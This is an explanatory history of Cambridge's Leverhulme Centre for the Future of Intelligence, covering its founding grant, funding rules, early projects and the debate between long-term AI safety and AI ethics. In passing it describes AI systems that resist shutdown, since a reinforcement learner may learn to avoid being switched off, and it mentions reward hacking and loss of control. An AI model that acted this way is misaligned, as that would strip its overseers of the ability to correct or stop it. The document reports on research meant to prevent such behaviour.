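# The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, from Long-Term AI Risk to AI Ethics and the Humanities

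## The Centre and the two kinds of concern about AI

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (the Centre, or CFI) is a research centre at the University of Cambridge that studies the nature, ethics and impact of artificial intelligence (AI). It opened in October 2016 with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research. Its researchers come from machine learning, philosophy, history, literary studies, design and other fields, and it has partner groups, or spokes, at Imperial College London and the University of California, Berkeley, according to the University of Cambridge's fundraising page *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*. Since November 2023 it has been part of Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity (the Institute), which also houses the Centre for Human-Inspired AI and the Centre for the Study of Existential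 Risk (CSER), where the proposal for CFI took shape. As of 2026, Rachel Adams is CFI's Executive Director. Stephen Cave is its Academic Director and co-directs the Institute, according to the Institute's notice *Dr Rachel Adams*.

The Leverhulme Centre grew out of CSER, which studies dangers that could end humanity or bring down civilisation, but it became widely known for research on bias, gender, race and the stories people tell about robots. The two centres' subjects belong to different kinds of concern about AI, each with its own methods and largely its own researchers.

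### Future systems and present ones

*Long-term risk* is serious or lasting harm from AI systems much more capable than those in use at the time. The main worry is that people will lose control of a system that outperforms them at planning and acting. Its goals would differ from the ones they meant to give it, and they could no longer correct it or switch it off. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine this capable would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Seth Baum (2016), a researcher on catastrophic risk, quotes Good's condition in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

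*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Some long-term risks from AI are existential, but others are not. A race between states to build advanced AI, for example, could do great and lasting damage yet leave humanity's prospects largely intact. An existential risk also need not involve AI, since a pandemic could be one.

Most researchers who work on these dangers call their field AI safety. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about superintelligence, meaning AI far above human ability. Later researchers turned those worries into technical problems. One is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Another is the value alignment problem, which is how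 people can give a system more capable than themselves goals that match their own. This problem is a good example of a long-term research question, and it was on the Centre's first list of projects, which appears in Business Insider's *Cambridge has opened a new £10 million research facility*.

*AI ethics* is the study of the moral and social problems that AI raises, and in practice most of it concerns systems in use or close to use. *Bridging the Gap* (2021), a paper on AI policy, lists problems ranging from algorithmic bias and opaque decisions to the safety of self-driving vehicles, criminal misuse and the erosion of democracy. Research questions in this field can be very specific. For example, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that an algorithm already used by a health system referred too few Black patients for care. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, count that result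 among the empirical work from which the field grew. Other people could check the result because the patients, the records and the algorithm all existed, whereas no such records exist for a machine that has not been built.

The two fields also explain failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look at the institutions and past inequities that a system encodes and spreads. Suppose a hiring program ranks women below men. A safety researcher might conclude that its designers were wrong to reward agreement with past hiring decisions and should set a better target. An ethics researcher would ask why those decisions were made and who has the authority to set the target, and a better target may not change either.

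Alongside AI ethics, the Centre took up the less common *cultural study of AI*, which examines how novels, films, journalism and the speeches of technologists portray intelligent machines, and how those portrayals affect the technology and its politics. A British Council article on the new Centre opened with Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the treacherous android in *Alien* (1979) and the robot Ava in *Ex Machina* (2015), and listed "our preconceptions" of AI among the Centre's subjects. This work belongs with the concerns about the present because its evidence already exists, although many of the stories are set in the far future. A scholar who asks why screen robots so often turn on their makers is studying the long-term scenario as culture, and does not need to take a view on whether it will come true.

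Some questions belong to both kinds. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, ask whether the injustices that current algorithmic systems perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality. The systems are ordinary ones and the harm has already started, yet the answer concerns people decades from now. Carina Prunkl was then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), an original partner of the Centre, and Jess Whittlestone was at the Centre itself. They argue that researchers use "near-term" and "long-term" to mean four separate things:

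- the capabilities of the systems in question, from current to far more advanced;
- the impacts, from immediate to distant;
- certainty, or how well anyone understands the problem;
- extremity, or how large the harm could be.

All four are matters of degree, and a project can be near-term on one and long-term on another. The inequality question involves current capabilities, distant impacts, little certainty and possibly very large stakes. Prunkl and Whittlestone use capabilities and impacts as the two axes of a chart. They place the AI Now Institute in New York in the corner for current systems and immediate effects, Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI along the edge for distant effects, and CFI across a much wider range. These placements are informed opinion rather than measurement, and one of the two worked at CFI, but they are useful evidence of how CFI looked from inside at the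 start of 2020.

What counts as a long-term risk also changes with what AI systems can do. By 2026, as Silva and Oduro point out, the safety frameworks published by leading AI companies contained thresholds for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for offensive cyber operations and for loss of control. Most had no threshold for discrimination. Concerns that once sounded philosophical had become part of company policy, and the term "long-term" no longer reliably indicated when people expected the harm to occur.

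### What the two sides disagree about

Part of the disagreement is about evidence. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He argued that people cannot work productively on a problem they cannot yet see. Those who give priority to advanced AI answer that the possible harm is so large that even speculative work is worth doing. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that the division may come mainly from this tension between how certain a harm is and how extreme it could be.

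They also describe an exchange in which the two sides argued about different questions. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the real dispute was whether work done now on a distant danger could be important and effective.

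Moral views also affect which problems a researcher has reason to study. Someone who thinks the worst-off come first has reason to study AI and social justice, whatever she believes about superintelligence, while someone who gives future generations equal weight with the living has reason to look further ahead. There is also a dispute over resources. Roytburg and Miller use the name "distraction argument" for the claim that attention to improbable catastrophes takes money and talent away from harms that marginalised people already suffer. They contrast it with a complaint from the engineering side that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too vague to build into a system.

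Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate the two groups are. They collected 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025 and mapped who had written with whom. About 83 percent of the collaborations were between researchers on the same side. But when papers were sorted by keywords, only about half of the researchers with two or more papers had stayed entirely on one side.

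Silva and Oduro measured how fast each side grew by having a language model classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. They found that safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213. They write from the ethics side and regard it as a loss that safety overtook ethics. But only 28 of 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with control, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which complicates the idea that catastrophe has taken over research. Most concerned the inner workings of models, attacks on them, or training them to behave. Historians and literary scholars seldom publish at these conferences, so the counts cannot show where the Centre stands between the two sides. If its emphasis shifted towards ethics and culture after 2020, though, it went against the trend in machine learning.

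### The setting in 2014 and 2015

Warnings about advanced AI reached a wide public in 2014. Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence* that year, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", a remark repeated in Business Insider's *Cambridge University is opening a £10 million centre*. Elon Musk and Bill Gates expressed similar fears, which the International Business Times cited as background to the new Centre. Companies were also spending heavily on AI. Google bought the AI company DeepMind for £400 million in January 2014, and Facebook had set up its own AI research centre.

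From 2 to 5 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, brought AI researchers from universities and companies to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to meet specialists in economics, law and ethics. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers kept the press out and forbade participants to attribute remarks, so that people could speak freely. An open letter calling for robust and beneficial AI followed, with a list of research priorities that covered economics, law, philosophy, computer security and the mathematical verification of software. The list's stated purpose was to increase the benefits of AI as well as to avoid its dangers. Musk put $10 million into a grants programme the same month.

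Two university centres already worked on such questions. Bostrom had founded FHI at Oxford in 2005, and the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had founded CSER at Cambridge in 2012. Some of the same people were involved in the Puerto Rico conference and CFI. Tallinn helped pay for the conference (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015), and before the end of the year Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's executive director, had won the money for CFI.

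The opposing case was just as public by the time the Centre opened. In his article of 6 October 2016, Baum reported that many AI researchers had reacted badly to the talk of superintelligence. He quoted Kate Crawford, then a principal researcher at Microsoft, who called it "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". Thirteen days later Hawking spoke at the Centre's launch. In a statement that the University of Cambridge (2016) released beforehand, he said powerful AI would be "either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity".

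### Working without a department's income

A university department's students bring it income and teaching work every year. It can employ lecturers on open-ended contracts, and it goes on teaching its subject after they retire. A research centre usually begins with money for a stated purpose. Grants pay for most of its posts, which end when the grants do, and the few people who stay throughout are often professors paid from elsewhere in the university. When a grant runs out, the centre must find another, persuade the university to take over the cost, or shrink.

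By these standards the Centre was well funded at the start. In *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center* (2015), Ó hÉigeartaigh announced ten years of funding and about ten new postdoctoral posts, which are fixed-term jobs for researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. He hoped the grant would help make lasting careers possible in the field, and said the Centre would try to raise additional, longer-term funding. But the £10 million grant averaged £1 million a year, and the new posts were to be divided among Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley. The University of Cambridge was still inviting donations for the Centre in 2026.

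By then the Centre's staff held a mixture of posts. Under the Centre's name, the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page includes an assistant research professor who co-directs a programme, an associate professor who directs a master's degree and a university assistant professor who handles admissions. These titles suggest that teaching had become a second source of support alongside research grants, though they don't show who pays the salaries or for how long.

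Money of this kind can change what a centre studies without anyone deciding to change it. For example, a postdoc working on long-term risk might leave for an AI company when her contract ends, while a colleague in literary studies wins a project grant that pays for two more posts like his own. After a few such rounds, the centre would have different staff under the same mission statement. A ten-year grant should slow this process because the centre need not follow every funder's interests, but the pressure to do so should grow as the grant nears its end.

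Grants also do not protect an institute from its host university. In 2018 the American funder Open Philanthropy recommended up to £13.4 million for FHI over three years. Oxford closed the institute in April 2024, after what its staff described as growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy.

### A change of aims, or uneven growth

The Centre's founding announcements do not quite support the view that it retreated from existential risk into ethics and the humanities, although its origins at CSER and Hawking's words at its launch might suggest this. Ó hÉigeartaigh put the long-term safe and beneficial development of AI at the Centre's core but gave it a broader remit than CSER's, and the University of Cambridge (2015) promised work on opportunities and challenges "both short and long term". The university's 2026 description still covers the near, middle and long term,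 though its examples now include feminist AI, AI-amplified injustice and the implications of AI for democracy.

Mission statements this broad are weak evidence of whether the Centre changed its aims or some parts of a broad plan grew faster than the rest, since almost any research on AI would fit them. Programmes, posts and publications are better evidence. If the Centre changed its aims, its leaders should at some point have closed the long-term work, handed it to others or stopped treating it as the core. If it only grew unevenly, that work should have continued at roughly its old size while newer subjects expanded.

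## The 2015 proposal and the terms of the grant

The Centre began as an entry in a competition. On 10 December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust announced a scheme for new research centres, each of which could receive up to £10 million over ten years. In its *Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015* (2015), the Trust asked for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" on a topic that mattered to contemporary societies. It expected each centre to draw on several disciplines but left the topic to the applicants.

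Each UK university could lead only one bid, so the AI proposal had to win Cambridge's backing before it could compete with other universities' bids. A research manager at an unnamed university described that stage in Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015), a post on a blog about research funding. Ten groups there put forward ideas, and a panel from across the faculties had to choose one. The manager complained of "somewhat scant guidelines", and academics wanted to know what "disruptive thinking" meant. According to the manager, the Trust also wanted a centre with no equivalent anywhere in the world.

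That condition would have been awkward for a proposal about superintelligence, because CSER and FHI already worked on that subject. A broader remit would have helped set the new centre apart from both. This is an inference from the rules, since none of the founding announcements explains why the applicants chose their remit. Still, some of the breadth of those documents may reflect what the competition rewarded.

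The Trust chose the Cambridge centre and three others, for forensic science at Dundee, functional materials at Liverpool and climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Together the four could cost £40 million, more than half of the £70 million the Trust's board awarded at its last meeting of 2015. The Trust wrote that the Cambridge centre would develop "a new interdisciplinary research field on the long-term impacts of artificial intelligence". This description covered only the long term, but "impacts" includes benefits as well as risks.

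### What the announcements promised

The news came out on 3 December 2015 in several versions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote an introduction for the website of the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the Puerto Rico conference, and the University of Cambridge issued a press release. Ó hÉigeartaigh described a long-term "core", which at first sight conflicts with the university's phrase "both short and long term".

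The difference is partly due to audience, since Ó hÉigeartaigh was addressing people who might want to work on AI safety. He opened by mentioning a new career guide to AI risk research and closed with news of jobs at FHI, CSER and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that works on the safety of advanced AI. He also said the Centre would build on the Puerto Rico research agenda. But the full press release follows his introduction on the same page, so his readers saw both phrases, and he evidently saw no conflict between them.

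The press release also has less about the present than "both short and long term" suggests. It begins with machines that might match human intelligence within this century and then far surpass it. The Centre was to explore the short- and long-term challenges of "this potentially epoch-making technological development", meaning, in context, human-level AI and what might follow. Current systems appear mainly in a quotation from Zoubin Ghahramani, the deputy director. He mentioned programs that recognise images, translate languages and drive cars, then said people needed to understand "where this is all leading".

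In his introduction, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, as a near-term example of what the broader remit would include. He also listed philosophical and practical questions about greater-than-human intelligence, should anyone develop it later this century. In the press release he named different kinds of intelligence, the responsible development of technology, and autonomous weapons and drones. Most of these topics extend CSER's interest in advanced AI in new directions. He didn't define "responsible development", which could cover almost anything in AI ethics.

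Three other announcements support the same conclusion. Trinity College, Cambridge, where Huw Price was a fellow, said in *Pioneering intelligent futures* that the Centre would study "long-term impacts", the Trust's phrase. CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) repeats the opening of the university's release after a short introduction. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), the school's director, Ian Goldin, described its earlier support for research on "potential long-term impacts" and welcomed the growth of the field.

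None of the five announcements mentions algorithmic bias, gender, race, colonial history or fiction, the subjects that later made the Centre widely known. The bid itself may have included some of them, since a press release leaves out most of a funding proposal. Price's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, written for philosophers of science after the opening, already listed projects on fair machine learning, democracy and AI narratives. But in the December 2015 announcements, the founders and their universities chose to give most prominence to advanced AI.

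### The founders and the part played by CRASSH

Price, the Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy at Cambridge, was to direct the Centre. Ghahramani, a professor of information engineering who worked on machine learning, was his deputy. Nick Bostrom led the Oxford spoke. Murray Shanahan, a specialist in cognitive robotics, led the one at Imperial College London, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, led the one at Berkeley. Two of the five were philosophers and three were AI researchers. None was a historian, literary scholar or social scientist, although the press release said social scientists would take part.

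The spokes also gave the long-term work a place outside Cambridge. Bostrom said the money would enable FHI to "significantly further scale up our own research", according to the Oxford Martin School. A shift in emphasis at the Cambridge hub would therefore not necessarily extend to Oxford, and a count of the Centre's work could differ depending on whether it included the spokes.

The best evidence that the humanities were part of the plan from the start is the role of CRASSH, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities. The announcements differ on that role. In his introduction for the Future of Life Institute, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the proposal "was developed at CSER". In its notice the same day, CSER credited both itself and CRASSH, and Trinity College, Cambridge, said that the two centres had "played pivotal roles". In its press release, the university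 credited Ó hÉigeartaigh with helping to develop the proposal and said that CRASSH supported the new centre. Price went further in the same release, saying that a proposal across four universities and many disciplines could not have succeeded without CRASSH's "vision and expertise".

Ó hÉigeartaigh may have left CRASSH out because readers interested in AI safety would not have known it. The fuller version is more believable because CSER itself shared the credit with CRASSH. CRASSH's contribution is harder to establish. "Vision" suggests ideas, while "expertise" could mean experience in assembling a large bid with partners in many fields. None of the announcements names a CRASSH researcher or a project that CRASSH would lead. Its involvement makes it unlikely that the humanities were an afterthought, but it doesn't show how much of the research was meant to be in the humanities.

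### The rules of the scheme

The fullest statement of the Trust's terms comes from the scheme's next round. Oxford Law Faculty's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round* reproduces the call for bids due in January 2018, more than two years after the Cambridge award. The Trust's January 2015 announcement was much shorter and referred applicants to its website for details.

| Term | Announcement of January 2015 | Call for the 2018 round |
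|---|---|---|
| Money | Up to £10 million over ten years | Up to £1 million a year for five to ten years |
| Bids | One per university as lead | One per university as lead |
| Partners | No mention | Other universities welcome as spokes, including foreign ones |
| Review | No mention | One review partway through the grant |
| Research staff | No mention | At least 75 percent of the money |
| Overheads | No mention | None |
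| Follow-on grant | No mention | Normally none |
| Disciplines | A range, perhaps in new combinations | The same, with a hope for more humanities and social science |

The clearest difference is that by 2018 a centre could run for as little as five years. The Trust also dropped the word "disruptive", which had puzzled applicants. The other terms weren't necessarily new, since a short announcement could have left them out, and there is separate evidence that most of them applied to the Centre.

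The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2020* (2020) stated that all Leverhulme Research Centres faced a review after five years. The Centre opened in October 2016, so its review would have fallen in about 2021. The trustees did not treat the review as a performance condition for accounting purposes, and they recorded the whole cost of each multi-year grant when they awarded it. They evidently expected to pay the full sum, but this was an accounting judgement, and they did not say what would happen after a bad review.

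Grant holders also had to report every year and at the end of the grant. The Trust graded these reports and considered the results against "the ambitions presented in the original bid". This gave the Centre's leaders some reason to stay close to their proposal. But because the proposal promised a new field spanning many disciplines, they could have shifted a good deal of effort between subjects and still kept to it.

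The Trust said in its 2018 call that it was not permitted to pay overheads, the shared costs of research such as buildings, heating and administration. The ban was probably in force in 2015 too. The host university had to supply offices and other support. A government fund that supports charity-funded research covered part of the cost, the Trust noted, but the rest could be large. The University of Glasgow warned in *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027*, a guide for its own applicants, that earlier centres had needed significant in-kind contributions from the departments involved. Cambridge was therefore paying for part of the Centre from the beginning.

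It is less certain that the 75 percent rule and the policy against follow-on grants applied to the first round. Research Professional News reported that the 2024 round would run along "markedly similar lines" to the earlier ones, which makes large differences unlikely. Ó hÉigeartaigh also said he aimed to build longer-lasting funding on top of the grant, as a founder might if he did not expect the Trust to renew it.

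Under the 2018 terms, it was up to a centre's leaders or its university to keep it going after its grant ended. Cambridge could in principle have proposed a new AI centre in a later round, but its chances narrowed. The Leverhulme Trust's *Trustees’ Annual Report and Financial Statements 2021* (2021) records that the Trust awarded the university a second centre, on life in the universe, in 2021. For the 2024 round, the Trust excluded any university that already hosted two centres, according to guidance from the University of Oxford, which itself hosted two. Under the same rule, Cambridge could not have led a bid either. The next round is due to open in February 2027, more than ten years after the Centre opened.

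In the 2018 call, the Trust also encouraged centres to seek money from other funders during the grant. If it gave the first centres the same advice, their leaders had reason to consider other funders' interests well before the grant's final years.

### What £1 million a year could buy

The size of the grant can mislead readers about the size of the Centre. If the Trust paid £1 million every year and the 75 percent rule applied, that would leave at least £750,000 a year for research staff.

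Another Trust scheme, the Early Career Fellowships, gives a rough price for a postdoc. In 2016 the Leverhulme Trust said the fellowships paid half the salary costs of a three-year post, plus up to £6,000 a year in expenses. By 2020 the most it would contribute was £93,000 over the three years. If £18,000 of that was for expenses, the remaining £75,000 was half the salary costs, so the full salary cost was £150,000, or £50,000 a year.

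At that cost, £750,000 pays for 15 posts, or fewer than four each if divided equally among Cambridge, Oxford, Imperial and Berkeley. If the £93,000 was all salary, each post cost £62,000 a year, and the total falls to 12, or three at each university. The posts may not have been divided equally, and salaries at Berkeley may have been quite different.

Even 12 to 15 posts is too high an estimate, because the same money had to cover other people. Under the 2018 rules, research staff costs included doctoral students and replacement teaching. A professor who led a project would usually stay on the university's payroll while the grant paid someone else to teach her classes. Doctoral students cost less than postdocs, but in 2020 the Trust's separate scheme for them still allowed £90,000 per student.

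Ó hÉigeartaigh's estimate of about ten new postdocs fits these sums well. Ten would cost £500,000 a year at the lower rate, leaving £250,000 for students, teaching cover and any other research salaries. Price later counted ten projects and said that most employed one or more postdocs. That suggests a similar number of postdocs, although other grants may have paid for some of them by then.

Inflation would have reduced the number of people the grant could pay for over time, so the Centre would have needed new money to stay the same size. The Leverhulme Trust's *Newsletter May 2015* (2015) told applicants to leave future pay awards out of their budgets. The Trust would try to cover the rises, but only up to the maximum value of a grant, which the Centre already had. Suppose that a post costs £50,000 in the first year and rises by 3 percent a year. By the tenth year it costs about £65,000, and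 the £750,000 that once paid for 15 people pays for between 11 and 12.

The length of the researchers' contracts may matter more for the Centre's direction than their number. Ó hÉigeartaigh expected the first researchers to start in about April 2017. On three-year contracts, they would have left or needed new funding in the spring of 2020, and their successors in the spring of 2023. The leaders would have had two chances to move most of the posts to different subjects, although actual contracts would have varied and some people would have left early.

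### The Trust's wish for more humanities

In its 2018 call, the Trust said it hoped new bids would "fold the social sciences and humanities more authentically into the mix", a preference that seems at first to explain the Centre's later reputation. Many first-round proposals had combined disciplines, it said, but had approached their subjects mainly through the physical and life sciences.

The Trust opened that call in September 2017, almost two years after it made the Cambridge award and nearly a year after the Centre opened, so the preference was not a condition of the grant. It was not obviously a criticism of the Centre either, since a philosopher directed the Centre and a humanities centre had helped to plan it. The complaint fits the other three winners better, because they worked on forensic science, materials and climate change.

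The preference suggests that the Centre's leaders could expand their work in the humanities without worrying that their main funder would object. It also became stronger. C2D3's *Restricted Call*, an undated notice from Cambridge's data science network about a later funding round, replaced the hope with an "expectation" that bids would integrate the humanities and social sciences. Any effect on the Centre would most likely have come through its five-year review, but there is no evidence that the reviewers applied the new standard to the earlier grant.

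The Trust's later choices are another reason not to make too much of it. The three centres it funded in 2021 were for nature recovery, life in the universe and the holobiont, which is an animal or plant together with the microbes that live in and on it. All three may have included social scientists or humanities scholars, but the centres' subjects came from the natural sciences.

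## First projects and the attempt to join near-term and long-term concerns, 2016–2019

The Centre opened in Cambridge on 19 October 2016. Stephen Hawking warned in his speech that AI could bring autonomous weapons, "new ways for the few to oppress the many" and great disruption to the economy, and that it might later develop a will of its own that conflicts with ours. The Long and Short published the speech in full as *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016). Only the last danger is the loss of control that I. J. Good had in mind in 1965.

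Margaret Boden, a pioneer in the study of AI who sat on the Centre's advisory panel, spoke the same evening. She was worried by AI's limitations, which she said "present grave dangers given uncritical use", whereas Hawking's last danger came from machines that are too capable.

### Nine projects, or seven, or ten

The first projects covered both near-term and long-term concerns. The Sociable's *Stephen Hawking inaugurates artificial intelligence research center at Cambridge* (2016) describes nine of them in a line each. The table adds a judgement, based on those short descriptions, of how closely each project dealt with long-term risk. "Indirect" means the results might help someone studying advanced AI, but the researchers did not set out to study its dangers.

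| Project | What the researchers planned to do | Link to long-term risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | Design ways to keep AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values | Direct |
| Horizon scanning and road-mapping | Map possible breakthroughs in AI and their social consequences | Direct |
| Policy and responsible innovation | Study how technologists, policymakers and others could work together on responsible development | Partial |
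| Autonomous weapons | Bring several disciplines to the question of regulation | Partial |
| Kinds of intelligence | Examine the notions of general intelligence used in AI | Indirect |
| Agents and persons | Ask whether AI could be an agent or a person, and what that would mean for people | Indirect |
| Trust and transparency | Develop processes that make AI systems transparent and reliable | Indirect |
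| Politics and policy | Examine what AI means for democratic accountability and representation | Indirect |
| Science, value and the future of intelligence | Examine ideas of value within the science of intelligence | Indirect |

Two of the nine projects dealt directly with long-term risk, though counting one of them is generous, since a map of possible breakthroughs could be mostly about the next few years. The two "partial" projects had roots in the long-term debate. According to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Completed Projects*, the researchers on responsible innovation hoped for a culture of "safety and benefits" in the AI industry and took the Puerto Rico open letter as a sign that one could develop. The other project studied autonomous weapons, which governments were already discussing. A group of governmental experts took up the subject at the United Nations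 in 2017, under the treaty on conventional weapons. The Centre also justified the project by its relevance to the future, on the grounds that military demand gives states a strong reason to develop high-level AI.

Value alignment is the clearest case of long-term work. The Cambridge-based Leverhulme Centre names teams at Oxford's FHI and at Stuart Russell's Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in Berkeley as the leaders in this area. Some of the Oxford work concerned reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Such a program may learn to avoid being switched off, because it collects no rewards while it is off. The researchers tried to change the learning process so that the program would not resist interruption. They also studied "active" learners, which incur a penalty each time they observe a reward and so have to decide when the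 information is worth having.

A reader of the project list could therefore overestimate how much technical safety research took place in Cambridge. When Oxford closed FHI in 2024, the Centre's network lost one of the two groups that had led this work.

The Long and Short reported that the Centre would begin with seven three-year projects, but Huw Price later counted ten. Price described the projects on alignment and fair machine learning as strongly technical, and placed those on democracy and narratives mainly in the social sciences and humanities. Philosophy of science was "very well represented". The narratives project is not on the October list and may be the tenth.

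Seven of the nine projects now appear in the Centre's archive of completed work. The other two are the project on kinds of intelligence, which led to tests based on animal cognition, and the one on trust and transparency, which the machine-learning researcher Adrian Weller led, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zoubin Ghahramani and Adrian Weller involved with the Centre for the Future* (2016). Three of the project leaders in the archive served from 2016 to March 2020, roughly the three years first planned. The projects on democracy and on values in science ended along with those on value alignment and horizon scanning, so the end of the first phase was not aimed at long-term risk in particular.

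### The report on malicious use

The best-known early publication with the Centre's name on it, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), examines how criminals, terrorists and governments might use AI to attack others, and how to forecast and prevent such attacks.

The report was only marginally the Centre's work. Of its 26 authors, seven gave FHI as an affiliation, four gave CSER and three gave the AI company OpenAI. The others came from think tanks, a security company, a digital rights group, a funder and other universities. Only one author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, listed the Centre as an affiliation. He was also at CSER, and his name is sixteenth in a list ordered by contribution. The report is therefore better evidence of the work of the Centre's closest partners than of its own staff's work.

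The research began with a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 for specialists in AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. Further research followed the workshop. The resulting paper describes hypothetical but plausible attacks and considers only technology that already existed, at least as a demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. Its forecasts are expert judgements rather than estimates from data, and some workshop participants may not have agreed with all of them.

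Brundage and colleagues expected AI to change threats in three ways:

- existing attacks would become cheaper, so that more people could carry them out against more targets;
- new attacks would appear, some too difficult for humans to perform unaided and some aimed at the weaknesses of AI systems themselves;
- typical attacks would become more effective, more precisely targeted and harder to trace.

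Spear phishing, or sending a fraudulent message written for a particular victim, illustrates the first change. A criminal who researches each victim can write convincing messages but not many of them, while the same message sent to a million people will fool few. A program that does the research and writing lets the criminal send convincing messages to many people.

The authors applied the same reasoning to physical attacks, such as swarms of small drones, and to threats to what they called political security, including surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos. Scholars of AI ethics also study these political threats.

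*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. AI researchers should take seriously the possibility that others will misuse their work, consider this risk when choosing what to study, and warn those affected when they can foresee a harmful application. The field should adopt good practices from areas with more experience of handling misuse, such as computer security. More kinds of people should also take part in the discussion. The most demanding idea for further study was to reconsider how openly scientists publish, starting with a risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern.

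Although existential-risk researchers did much of the work, they largely excluded the future of superhuman AI. They also excluded threats that arise without malice, such as mass unemployment or a "race to the bottom" in which competing developers neglect safety. They observed that earlier work on AI and society had paid more attention to unintentional harms such as algorithmic bias. They mainly distinguished between deliberate and accidental harm, which had little to do with when the harm occurs.

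### The rhetoric of a race

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) had already examined the danger of a race in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, written in November 2017. They observed that people increasingly described AI development as a race, sometimes a military one. They thought this language reflected real changes, since companies were competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it aimed to lead the world in AI. But they treated the language and the competition as separate sources of risk, either of which could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely.

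The usual case for racing helps explain how talk alone could do this. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which cites the earlier paper, presents that case as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each gain by acting selfishly but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Here, two states can each race towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as broadly capable as a person) or hold back. Each state would most like to race alone. Its second choice is for both to hold back, its third is for both to race, and its last is to hold back alone. Racing is better for each state whatever the other does, so both race and get their third choice instead of their second.

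In a true prisoner's dilemma, rhetoric would change little, because each state would race anyway. *Against racing to AGI* disputes that states' preferences are ordered this way, arguing that racing raises the risks for the racer too and that people may overestimate the prize. The worry about rhetoric has most force if each state would in fact prefer that both hold back, because what it believes about the other then decides whether it races. A state that hears every day that its rival is racing will race as well, and its rival will take that as proof that the race is real.

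In their five-page paper, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh discussed potential risks and argued for taking the language seriously, but they gave no way to estimate how much it matters. They also considered what researchers could do about the problem and how to describe the development of powerful AI in ways that would encourage cooperation.

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* shared the best paper award at a new conference on AI, ethics and society. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Best Paper Award* (2018), the executive directors of the two Cambridge centres wrote the paper, and the sponsor was the Partnership on AI, which brings together leading AI companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh later returned to the subject in a joint paper on Silicon Valley and the supposed race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on that paper.

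The race paper is hard to classify as near-term or long-term. Its evidence was what politicians and companies were saying in 2017, but the possible harms included war and badly controlled AI.

### The argument for a bridge

The same two directors then defended this kind of mixture in general terms. The editors of a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, invited them to contribute, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and the result appeared in its first issue. In two pages, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the division of the debate into two camps a mistake. Their argument has these steps:

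1. People often divide the problems of AI into two sets, one of immediate or imminent challenges and one of less certain, longer-term concerns.
2. Two seemingly separate communities study these problems, and people often regard the problems as entirely disconnected.
3. But the research directions, policies and collaborations that people develop now could significantly affect what happens in the long term.
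4. Researchers who care most about the long term therefore have a reason to pay attention to the short term.
5. Researchers who care most about the short term could, for their part, benefit from the forecasts and contingency plans of the other group.
6. Each group therefore has good reason to take the other's work seriously.

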